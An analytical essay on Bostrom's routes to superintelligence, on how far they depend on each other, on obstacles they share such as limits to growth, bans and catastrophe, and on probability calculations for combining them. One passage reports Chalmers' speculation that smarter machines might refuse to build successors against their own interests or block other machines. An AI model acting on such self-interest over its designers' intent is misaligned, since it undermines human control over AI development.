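It also assumes that each route is a separate attempt to reach superintelligence. Enhancement looks almost unrelated to AI in the table, but enhanced scientists might help to build it.

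### Which routes depend on each other most

Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that the routes have different requirements. Genetic enhancement does not require minds to be computable. Emulation does not require a theory of intelligence, and it has its own bottlenecks, such as brain scanning.

How far these gaps protect emulation from a failure of AI depends on why AI fails. If deep learning stagnated because its methods had reached their limits, emulation would be largely unaffected, but if the cause was that computing power had stopped growing, that would hold back both routes.

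Among Bostrom's five routes, AI and powerful brain-computer interfaces look like the most dependent pair, because the interface may require human-level AI as a component. AI and organisations that rely heavily on it come next. An organisation made up of people depends on AI much less, but is also less likely to become superintelligent. Neuromorphic AI, if counted separately, is closely tied to emulation, since both need neuroscience and hardware and work on one can help the other.

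AI and emulation as a whole are partly independent. Both depend on hardware and on computers being able to do what intelligence requires. They differ in whether they need a theory of intelligence or a scan of the brain, so either could plausibly fail while the other succeeds.

Genetic enhancement and emulation look like the least dependent pair of routes, followed closely by genetic enhancement and AI. We would learn almost nothing about whether embryo selection works from a failure to scan brains or to find better algorithms. But enhancement is also the route that Bostrom expects to reach only weak superintelligence. AI and emulation could go much further, but they have more in common with each other. The extra routes therefore add an amount of confidence that depends partly on whether weak superintelligence is enough.

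## Which route comes first, and what that does to the others

Some writers think the order in which the routes succeed matters more than how many routes there are. The first success would change the prospects of the others, either by providing tools that make them more likely to succeed or by making them irrelevant. For example, if AI became superintelligent before anyone had emulated a brain, emulation might still work one day, but superintelligence would already exist.

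This kind of irrelevance does not weaken Bostrom's argument about blocked paths, because a backup route is worth having even if it is usually not needed. Dependence between routes is a bigger problem. If emulation could work only with tools that a successful AI would supply, it would fail whenever AI failed, which is when a backup is needed.

### Technology coupling

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for a predictable link in timing, where developing one technology strongly tends to bring about another. The other technology may be a necessary precursor, or an application so obvious that somebody will pursue it. For example, a country that builds a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit has nearly built a missile that can carry a warhead to another continent.

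He introduced the idea to warn people against promoting a route without asking what else it would produce. Suppose someone thinks emulation would be the safest kind of machine intelligence and neuromorphic AI the least safe. They might fund emulation and get neuromorphic AI instead, because the brain research made it possible first. His motive was safety, but the coupling is a factual question about whether a half-finished emulation project would teach researchers enough to build an AI.

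### AI before emulation

Bostrom thinks there is a good chance that trying to emulate a brain would lead to advances in AI first. An emulation project would collect a lot of anatomical data and improve scientists' models of networks in the cortex, and AI researchers could use both long before anyone had a complete brain running on a computer.

AI researchers have borrowed from the study of minds and brains before. Work on the anatomy of the nervous system inspired the first artificial neurons, and behaviourist psychology inspired reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Bostrom also lists questions that brain research might still answer, such as how the brain holds structured information in working memory, but he calls the strength of the link between brain research and AI debatable.

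Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached a similar view in a 2014 comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Grace had suggested that emulation might arrive as a sudden jump, because engineers would be stealing a finished technology instead of designing one. She compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced machinery, where a slightly better pick gains the thief nothing until the door opens.

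Christiano replied that copying a brain in detail and drawing useful principles from it lie on a continuum. Partly understanding the brain could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce some features of human thought, or improve other kinds of AI. He therefore thought emulation "somewhat unlikely", and expected AI progress to accelerate as people learned more from the brain. But if neuroscience stayed poor while imaging and computing became very good, he thought people might run an emulation they did not understand, and that could be a huge jump.

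So the disagreement is about whether understanding comes before copying. Grace still expected a jump across much of Christiano's continuum, and said she could think of nothing else that people try to copy this way. Neither side therefore has a track record to cite.

Despite the spillover, emulation could still serve as a backup, since a faithful copy of a brain might work where neuromorphic AI had failed. But if engineers built good working models from excellent brain maps and still got nothing intelligent, they would have reason to suspect that the models left something out. An emulation built from the same models would then probably fail too.

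Emulation needs scanning, hardware and models of neurons, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes Bostrom's point that the order in which these mature affects how much warning people get. He expected more warning from emulation than from AI, because emulation needs so many laborious steps. In 2014 he was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, whereas an unexpected idea might produce AI at any time.

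Cheap hardware would favour some kinds of AI over others. *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of Grace's notes, illustrates this with a curve for the board game Go, along which a weaker algorithm on more hardware plays as well as a better algorithm on less. A program that repeats evolution by brute force is at the far end of such a curve. Christiano took Bostrom's estimate that this would need between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is a year's work by a computer that does one calculation a second. He guessed that a successful program might be worth $500 billion, which would buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years. At the rate of hardware progress in 2014, 35 years would narrow the gap from between ten and twenty orders of magnitude to between five and fifteen.

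Another member pointed out that the estimate covers only the simulated neurons. Testing each creature's intelligence would take more computation, perhaps much more. Brute-force evolution therefore looked very unlikely to come first, although Christiano thought even a 10% chance of its becoming feasible within twenty years would be extremely interesting.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

The economist Robin Hanson expects the opposite order. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy dominated by brain emulations, which he calls "ems". He told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that the book works out what the world would look like if ems were the first cheap human-level AI. Most ems would be copies of the best few hundred people. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would probably count as a speed superintelligence on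 Bostrom's definition.

Hanson argued mainly from rates of progress, estimating that at past rates conventional AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level, whereas ems would arrive within roughly a century. He also discounted impressive demonstrations of AI. Similar demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school in physics for AI research in 1983, and he worked in the field for nine years before deciding that he had misjudged how close the goal was.

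The argument assumes that human-level intelligence is complex and hard to understand, so copying it is easier than designing it. A reviewer of *The Age of Em* found this one of the book's most uncertain assumptions. Bostrom and Christiano also disagree with Hanson on this point, and expect researchers to learn useful principles from the brain. Hanson compares studying an emulated brain to reading another programmer's tangled code, which teaches very little, and he doubts that it would even double the pace of AI research.

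Critics object that even if ems came first, AI would follow within hours. Their calculation starts with about a thousand AI researchers of average quality. Replacing them with a million ems, each a hundred times as productive and a million times as fast, would speed up research a hundred billion times. Three centuries of work would then take a tenth of a second.

Hanson answers that a million ems running a million times faster than humans would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would first have to grow enormously. He adds that, where economists have measured it, useful progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. He also thinks most innovation comes from outside formal research.

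Hanson's own estimate puts human-level AI about twenty economic doublings away, which would take three centuries at the current rate of about one every fifteen years. If brain emulations, or ems, arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An em economy might double every month, so AI would follow in about ten months. A fast em could fit a career of a hundred years or more into each doubling, so the ems would experience the gap as at least ten centuries. Even on Hanson's estimate, then, AI would arrive soon after emulation in calendar time. The two routes would tend to succeed together, with emulation speeding up AI mainly by speeding up the whole economy.

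Hanson once held that ems would come first even if they took many centuries, but he has since become less confident about the order. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, called emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on large language models to reach human level first. He put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and was fairly sure that it would not come within thirty years. Later language models have far outperformed GPT-3, so his guess is a poor guide to the odds in 2026. But Hanson (2026) returned to the em scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, ten years after the book.

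He has also argued that there may be a deadline. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog, assumes that innovation rises and falls with the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink once population does. Suppose it now doubles every D years and will later halve every H years. Everything it produced during the endless decline would equal what a growing economy of the same starting size would produce in

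T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

The formula sets the shrinking economy's total, which is proportional to its halving time H, equal to the growing economy's total over T years, which is proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1), where D is its doubling time. With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, T is about 43. If the decline starts in thirty years, the world has about 73 more years' worth of innovation at past growth rates. Other fertility assumptions give 58 to 92.

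On this model, the first route to succeed could determine whether work on the others can continue. Cheap human-level machines of any kind could replace the missing workers and keep innovation going, which would help every unfinished route. If none arrived in time, the remaining routes might be delayed by centuries. One reader objected that Hanson has cause and effect backwards, since innovation made population growth possible. The reader also argued that better support for innovators could outweigh the effect of a smaller population.

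### Enhanced people first

In The Conversation, Bostrom favored enhancing humans first, which he called "perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence". He proposed genetic engineering together with reforms to make institutions wiser. He accepted that enhanced people would build superintelligent machines sooner, but hoped they would manage the change more competently.

Bostrom argues in his book that if AI arrives sooner only because people are thinking faster, they can still do as much thinking about how to control it in the shorter time. He adds that controlling a superintelligence depends heavily on insight, while building one depends more on experiment, so greater intelligence should help more with control than with building.

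The proposal recommends an order but gives no reason to expect that events will follow it. If AI reached superintelligence before the first enhanced children grew up, enhancement would come too late to be a substitute for AI or a step toward it. The proposal therefore works only if AI development turns out to be slow or governments slow it down.

A stronger version would halt AI and put the effort into raising human intelligence. Normally, a failure of AI would leave the prospects of enhancement about the same or slightly worse. But if AI failed because governments had banned it and moved the money to genetics, its failure would make enhancement more likely to succeed. Two routes linked in this way are less likely to both fail than two independent ones.

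The protection is limited, because voters who feared superintelligent machines might also fear superintelligent people and ban both. Bostrom also estimates that genetic enhancement would reach only weak superintelligence. To go further, the enhanced generation would have to lift the ban on AI, and enhancement would then have been a step towards AI.

### What experts have said about the order

Müller and Bostrom's survey asked respondents only which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, so its results don't forecast which route will come first. Some respondents who chose emulation may have meant that research on it would help AI, which is the spillover Bostrom predicts.

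The survey predates large language models, so it is useful here mainly for showing how much opinion varied between groups of researchers. Emulation was popular at conferences on artificial general intelligence but not among the most cited AI authors. The conference attendees had chosen to work on an ambitious goal, and may have been more willing than other AI researchers to take emulation seriously.

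Hanson later compared two routes directly, but his guess is one person's judgement. He compared emulation only with AI based on large language models, which leaves some probability for other kinds of AI.

### How progress on one route affects the rest

AI has the widest effects on the other routes, and most of these effects begin well before superintelligence. Emulation needs image-recognition software to trace the connections in brain scans. Brain-computer interfaces need software to interpret the brain's signals. Genetic selection needs statistical methods to find which genes are associated with a trait. Better AI should help all three, which would make the routes' success more correlated.

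The other routes are weaker backups if AI research stalls before it produces tools that would help them. Suppose, with invented figures, that emulation has a 30% chance of success with good AI tools and a 10% chance without them. It would keep the 30% chance if AI research stalled after producing the tools, but would have only 10% if the stall came earlier. Good image-recognition software already exists, so emulation would have at least that tool even if AI research stalled today.

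A superintelligent AI would make the other routes irrelevant to whether superintelligence arrives, though it might still develop them for other purposes. Bostrom thinks mature AI would make emulation obsolete except as a way of preserving particular people's minds. But if emulation came first, he would expect a second transition, from emulations to more powerful AI. He imagines a team with a six-month lead whose emulations run 100,000 times faster than humans, which would give them 50,000 years of thinking time before their rivals caught up. Early emulation could therefore ensure that superintelligence arrives, but AI could still determine how capable it becomes.

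Knowledge from brain mapping helps AI, and it could help enhancement too. Bostrom expects a push for emulation to advance neuroscience in general, perhaps including ways to improve human thinking. Because these routes share a source of knowledge, progress on one helps the other, but neither makes the other irrelevant unless it reaches superintelligence first.

Enhanced people would help with almost every other route. The diagram in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* has arrows to both AI and emulation from enhancement and from networks and organisations, but not from brain-computer interfaces. One reader asked why, since an interface that made researchers cleverer should also speed up their work. The omission makes sense if interfaces will never make anyone much cleverer, which is roughly Bostrom's view.

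Another reader thought interfaces might even come first, because hardware progress had begun to slow and interfaces seemed to depend less on computing power than AI or emulation do. By the same reasoning, a slowdown would favour genetic enhancement even more, since it hardly depends on faster computers. Enhanced scientists might then find algorithms that needed less hardware, putting AI back within reach. They could do much less for emulation, which needs more computing power.

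## Obstacles that would stop several routes at once

A backup route is useful only if the obstacle that stopped the first route doesn't stop it too. A Fourmilab review of Bostrom's book names three things that could keep machines from becoming more intelligent than any human this century: a physical limit on cheap computing power, an economic or social collapse, and a decision to give up the technology. Only a collapse would affect every route. If people gave up only AI, they could still pursue the other routes.

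Some sceptics argue that intelligence cannot grow far beyond the human level, or that a computer can never do what a brain does.

### Limits on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts the common expectation that AI will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are.

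This would take extraordinary growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a specific date. In one of Bostrom's models, that date is 18 months after the start. Thorstad warns that such growth tends to level off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in November 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

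Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and he sees several reasons to expect slower growth. One is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first, which would slow AI research too. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with far more labour and money.

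Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Mining materials and building chip factories take time no matter how clever the designers are. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

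Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting exponential progress, conceded something similar when the writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kelly quotes him in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* as saying that AI advances one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation.

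This evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. More generally, Chalmers points out that an argument for explosive growth may work on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Neither measure is obviously the right one.

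### Replies to Thorstad

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects that a 10% gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. As an example, he argues that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that high returns will last. He also doubts the difference in ability was small.

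Bostrom's argument for explosive growth rests on a simple equation:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose an AI does the research to improve itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic.

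To support his claim that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in hardware and software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the figures for chip research show. He argues that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's own equation would not give even exponential growth.

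Superintelligence could arrive without explosive growth. In an invented example, the first 10% improvement in a machine's ability takes a year, and each further 10% takes 20% longer than the one before. The machine would double its ability in about 16 years, but a tenfold gain would take about 470 years and a thousandfold gain about three million. If the machine started at the level of the best humans, these diminishing returns would rule out an explosion but not weak superintelligence. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that aims only a little beyond present knowledge.

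Diminishing returns would rule out superintelligence only if the gains shrank so quickly that their total stayed small, or if people stopped paying for them. Thorstad's evidence shows that progress becomes more expensive, but not that it approaches a ceiling.

### How slow growth affects each route

Every route would become harder as researchers used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad notes that Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulation may soon bring diminishing returns. But limits on chips and power would mainly hold back AI and emulation, while slow experiments would mainly hold back enhancement.

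Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He points out that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The need for physical experiments hinders AI less than the other routes, because AI researchers can run many of their experiments on computers. It probably hinders enhancement most. The philosopher David Pearce, in *Biointelligence explosion*, expects long-term randomised trials of radical genetic enhancement to take decades.

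Growth can slow even in organisations that improve themselves. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who regards a company such as Intel as a superhuman intelligence that already improves itself. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which help them design the next ones. But Intel's growth has slowed, as growth does at most large technology companies. Intel falls well short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so the example shows only that a feedback loop need not lead to an explosion.

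Vinding adds that intelligence is only part of the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster. He estimates that most machines and energy technologies already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice more. This limits what a superintelligence could do, but an intellect could still greatly outperform ours even if it had to wait for power stations to be built.

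AI results from 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure on which AI performance grows exponentially. One candidate, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

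This largely answers the challenge, although a system that can do tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more intelligent. The results also don't show that ideas are getting easier to find. Investment in hardware has been growing fast, so developers may be buying steady progress with ever larger budgets, as the chip industry did.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so writing code was evidently not the only bottleneck for releases.

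### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Kelly also objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody would rank squirrels above people. Zoologists cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence, because animals excel at different kinds of thinking.

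Even if intelligence has no single scale, superintelligence is still a meaningful idea. If it were meaningless, every route would be undermined at once. A mind that did better than the best humans at mathematics, engineering, persuasion and planning would be ahead of them across these domains, whatever weight we gave to each. Bostrom's definition refers to many domains, which people can check one by one.

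Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion works without the word "intelligence". It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. Improving this ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. If programming improved explosively while scientific reasoning did not, the result would be much less interesting. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He considers the strength of such correlations an open question, but suspects that enough abilities would improve together.

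Kelly's better argument is that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. Machines as a class can beat a person at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He likewise expects many kinds of AI mind, each far ahead of us in some ways and behind in others.

Such trade-offs would be a serious obstacle to a single all-round intellect, but a much smaller one to a collective. A group of specialist systems could pass each problem to whichever was best at it. Kelly expects people to combine different kinds of thinking into complex "societies of mind", but he denies that any one entity will do everything better than we do. How much this matters depends partly on whether the group counts as one entity. Under Bostrom's definition, a group can be superintelligent.

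Recent AI systems have been as uneven as Kelly would expect. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same system scored 62.7% in the standard test on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. With context-management features that OpenAI designed, it scored 99.9%. The best score in March was about 0.5%. A system can therefore be far ahead in one domain and behind in another, but the gap may not last long.

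Kelly also claims that intelligence must have a limit, because every physical quantity has one, and that we might already be at it. Intelligence may have a limit, but that limit could be far above us. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the maximum so recently. Bostrom suggests, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that role by getting there first.

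Bostrom's reply makes it unlikely that we are at the maximum, but it doesn't show how easily anyone could move beyond our level. Researchers might reach a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a design can change in so many directions, and because designers can jump to a quite different design, while evolution has to proceed by small steps. The ability to jump helps AI most, since embryo selection works with existing human genes and cannot jump so far. Kelly grants that he could be wrong and thinks the chance of a superhuman AI is very low but above zero.

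### Minds that computers cannot copy

A different obstacle would arise if thinking were not computation. J. R. Lucas argued for this using Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A computer that proves theorems follows such a system, so there is a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human can see that this statement is true, and concluded that no such machine is equivalent to a human mind. A common reply is that the human can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, which would be hard to know about a system as complicated as a human mind.

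Even if Lucas were right, machines might still outperform people at chemistry, engineering and most of mathematics. An AI program can succeed without working the way a brain does. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results are good evidence of this, but they do not show whether a computer could copy a brain.

Kelly offers a more practical version of the objection. He accepts that any universal computer with unlimited memory and time could run any computation. Real computers have neither, and he argues that the material a mind runs on affects what it can do well in real time. He concludes that only something very like human tissue will produce very human-like thought. He adds that we think with our whole bodies, including the nervous system in the gut, so a copy of the brain alone would leave out part of how we think.

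This threatens emulation far more than AI. A faithful emulation that ran at a thousandth of human speed would not be a speed superintelligence. Kelly expects large AI systems on silicon to be powerful, and he regards their being unlike us as their main advantage. Engineers might instead grow artificial brains from human-like neurons, but he points out that the closer these came to real brain tissue, the cheaper it would be to have a child. A mind made of living tissue would also lose the speed and easy copying that make emulation attractive.

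John Searle and Ned Block have questioned whether an emulated brain would have a mind. The answer matters greatly to anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but lacking a mind would not stop a machine from outperforming us.

An obstacle would also block AI only if high performance required something that computers cannot reproduce. Nonphysical influences on the brain, which Chalmers thinks unlikely, might be such an obstacle if nobody could create them artificially. But they would not block enhancement, since an enhanced brain would still have whatever an ordinary brain has.

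### Bans and slowdowns

Chalmers thinks that if superintelligence never arrives, the most likely reason is motivation. People might lose interest in building it, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Machines somewhat smarter than us might also decline to build successors, because we designed them that way or because they judged that successors would be against their interests. Chalmers accepts that a single machine determined to build smarter ones may be enough to continue the process if it comes first, but otherwise other machines might be able to stop it.

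He also doubts that governments would prevent AI for long. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the technology first. Even a ban with only a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. A ban can therefore do more to prevent superintelligence by a given date than to prevent it for ever.

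Whether a ban would stop several routes depends on what it covers. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The demand names no technology, so taken literally it would apply to a superintelligent emulation and perhaps even to genetic enhancement. But the introduction is about AI companies, so the signatories probably did not have embryo selection in mind.

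In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would work mainly by controlling computer chips. An international authority would monitor collections of advanced AI chips above a certain size, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient AI methods.

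The treaty is about AI, but it could also restrict emulation, because an emulated brain would probably need far more than eight chips. It would not restrict embryo selection, and Yudkowsky has supported making people smarter as an alternative to building superintelligent machines. Such a treaty could therefore stop both AI and emulation, while making enhancement more likely if money and talent moved there.

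The 2026 calls to slow AI are milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. All three steps concern AI, and none would prohibit it. A delay of a year or two would hardly help enhancement, but a thirty-year ban could give selected embryos time to grow up.

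Enhancement also faces restrictions, including laws on embryo selection and editing in some countries. Pearce expects ethics committees to reject most formal proposals for genetic enhancement unless there is an ideological and political revolution. If governments banned AI and kept these restrictions, better organisations would be the main route left, and Bostrom doubts that this route would lead beyond weak superintelligence.

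### Catastrophe and long decline

A severe enough catastrophe would stop every route, and Bostrom makes an exception for one when he predicts superintelligence. Chalmers says he cannot rule out a global war or a nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress before anyone builds human-level AI. Such a catastrophe would stop embryo laboratories as well as data centres, because both need electricity and trained staff.

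A smaller disaster could leave some routes open. A war that destroyed the most advanced chip factories would set back AI and emulation by years, while embryo selection continued at fertility clinics in other countries. A collapse followed by recovery would delay every route, but only extinction or permanent collapse would rule out superintelligence.

A catastrophe would be an obstacle to superintelligence only if it came first. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, though he doubts that such figures have a firm scientific basis. If a superintelligent machine caused that catastrophe, superintelligence would already have arrived.

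Economic decline of the kind that Robin Hanson models would work more slowly. The routes would compete for fewer researchers and less money. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of resources such as energy. He thinks the foreseeable supply will probably be enough for many generations of smarter-than-human AI, but this depends on an economy able to use it.

Slow routes are more exposed to catastrophe than fast ones. If each year brought a 0.2% chance (an invented figure) of a disaster that ended research permanently, the total chance would be about 4% over twenty years and 18% over a hundred. A failure of computing would not stop genetic enhancement, but that route is slow, so it would face this risk for more years than a faster one.

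## How much several routes add to the probability that one succeeds

If some obstacles stop several routes at once, extra routes add less to the probability that one succeeds than they would if the routes were independent. Probability theory lets us calculate how much less. Nobody knows how likely any route is to succeed, so the following examples use invented probabilities for the routes to show how they combine.

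### Four routes with a 30% chance each

Suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. At least one succeeds unless all four fail. Each has a 70% chance of failing, and because they are independent we can multiply: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.24. That leaves a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. In general, if independent routes have chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

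P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose instead that all four routes need the same condition, such as continued growth in computing power, and that it has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each route independently has a 60% chance of success. If it does not, all four fail. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a forecaster who studied the routes one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is much lower. When the condition holds, all four fail 0.4⁴ of the time, or about 2.6%, so at least one succeeds about 97.4% of the time. Since the condition holds half the time, that chance is about 49% overall.

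If the four routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%, and three of the routes add nothing.

| Number of routes, each with a 30% chance | Independent | One shared condition | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

A long enough list of independent routes makes success almost certain. But if every route depends on the same condition, and that condition has a 50% chance of being met, adding routes can't raise the chance of success above 50%, and the first two or three routes provide most of that. Whether all the routes share a requirement therefore matters more than whether there are five of them or eight.

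Routes that share no technology can also be dependent, because we are unsure how hard superintelligence is to reach. Suppose it is equally likely to be fairly easy, giving each route a 50% chance, or very hard, giving each a 10% chance. The average is again 30%. The chance that at least one of four routes succeeds is then 94% in the easy case and 34% in the hard case, which averages to 64%. That is below the 76% for independent routes but well above the 49% for routes that all need the same condition.

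### The lowest and highest possible totals

However the routes are connected, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot be lower than the chance of the likeliest route, because that route would be enough on its own. It also cannot be higher than the sum of the separate chances, or higher than 100% if they add up to more than that:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 1 if that is smaller.

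If two routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds must lie between 30% and 60%. With four such routes, it could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, so the separate chances alone are of very little use for estimating it.

Assuming independence gives a figure between these limits, and the true figure can be higher or lower. For example, a ban on AI that moved money into genetics would make enhancement more likely to succeed when AI failed. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of success, and enhancement has a 60% chance if AI fails but only 10% if AI succeeds. Enhancement's overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, compared with 72% if the two were independent with the same overall chances.

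A forecast for a single route can be ambiguous. "Emulation has a 30% chance" might mean that emulation would work 30% of the time if people kept trying, or that it will arrive 30% of the time. Suppose people would abandon emulation as soon as AI succeeded. If AI has a 30% chance and emulation would independently work 30% of the time, emulation arrives only 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of the time. The chance of at least one success is still 51%. Treating the 21% as independent of AI would give about 45%, because it would count AI's success against emulation twice.

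### What one failure tells us about the next route

In the shared-condition example, suppose the first route fails and we do not know why. There was a 50% chance that the condition did not hold and a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that it held but the route failed anyway, which gives a 70% chance of failure. Given the failure, the chance that the condition holds is therefore 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. The next route has a 60% chance of success if the condition holds, so its overall chance drops from 30% to about 17%.

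Each further unexplained failure makes the condition look less likely. After two failures the next route has a chance of about 8%, and after three the last route has less than 4%. If the routes were independent, each would still have a 30% chance. In the task-difficulty example, where each route has a 10% chance even in the hard case, one failure lowers the next route's chance only to about 24%.

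The next route's chance depends on why AI failed. If AI failed even though we knew the shared condition held, the next route's chance would rise to 60%, because the condition would no longer be in doubt. If AI failed because the condition did not hold, the next route would have no chance.

### What the other routes add to AI

Bostrom expects AI to reach full superintelligence first, so it makes sense to start with AI and ask what the other routes add. At least one route succeeds if AI succeeds, or if AI fails and another route succeeds. These two cases cannot both happen, so we can add them:

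P(at least one succeeds) = P(AI succeeds) + P(AI fails) × P(another succeeds, given that AI fails).

The other routes add the last product to the probability of success. This holds for any kind of dependence, because the final probability already accounts for it. The calculation of how much enhanced scientists might add to unaided AI research, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, had the same form.

Suppose AI has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence, and three other routes, independent of AI and of each other, have a 10% chance each. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. But they make a difference only in the 10% of cases where AI fails, so they add 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability. If AI's failure would cut each of their chances to 3%, they would add only about 0.9 points.

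| AI's chance of success | Points added if the others keep a 10% chance each | Points added if AI's failure cuts them to 3% each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 21.7 | 7.0 |

The other routes can add at most the probability that AI fails, so they barely change the overall estimate for someone who is nearly certain that AI will succeed. They can add much more for someone who doubts AI, but only if those doubts are specific to AI. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance because neural networks seem to lack something essential can reasonably keep using the middle column. Someone who doubts AI because they think no mind could be much cleverer than ours should use the right-hand column, or expect the other routes to add even less.

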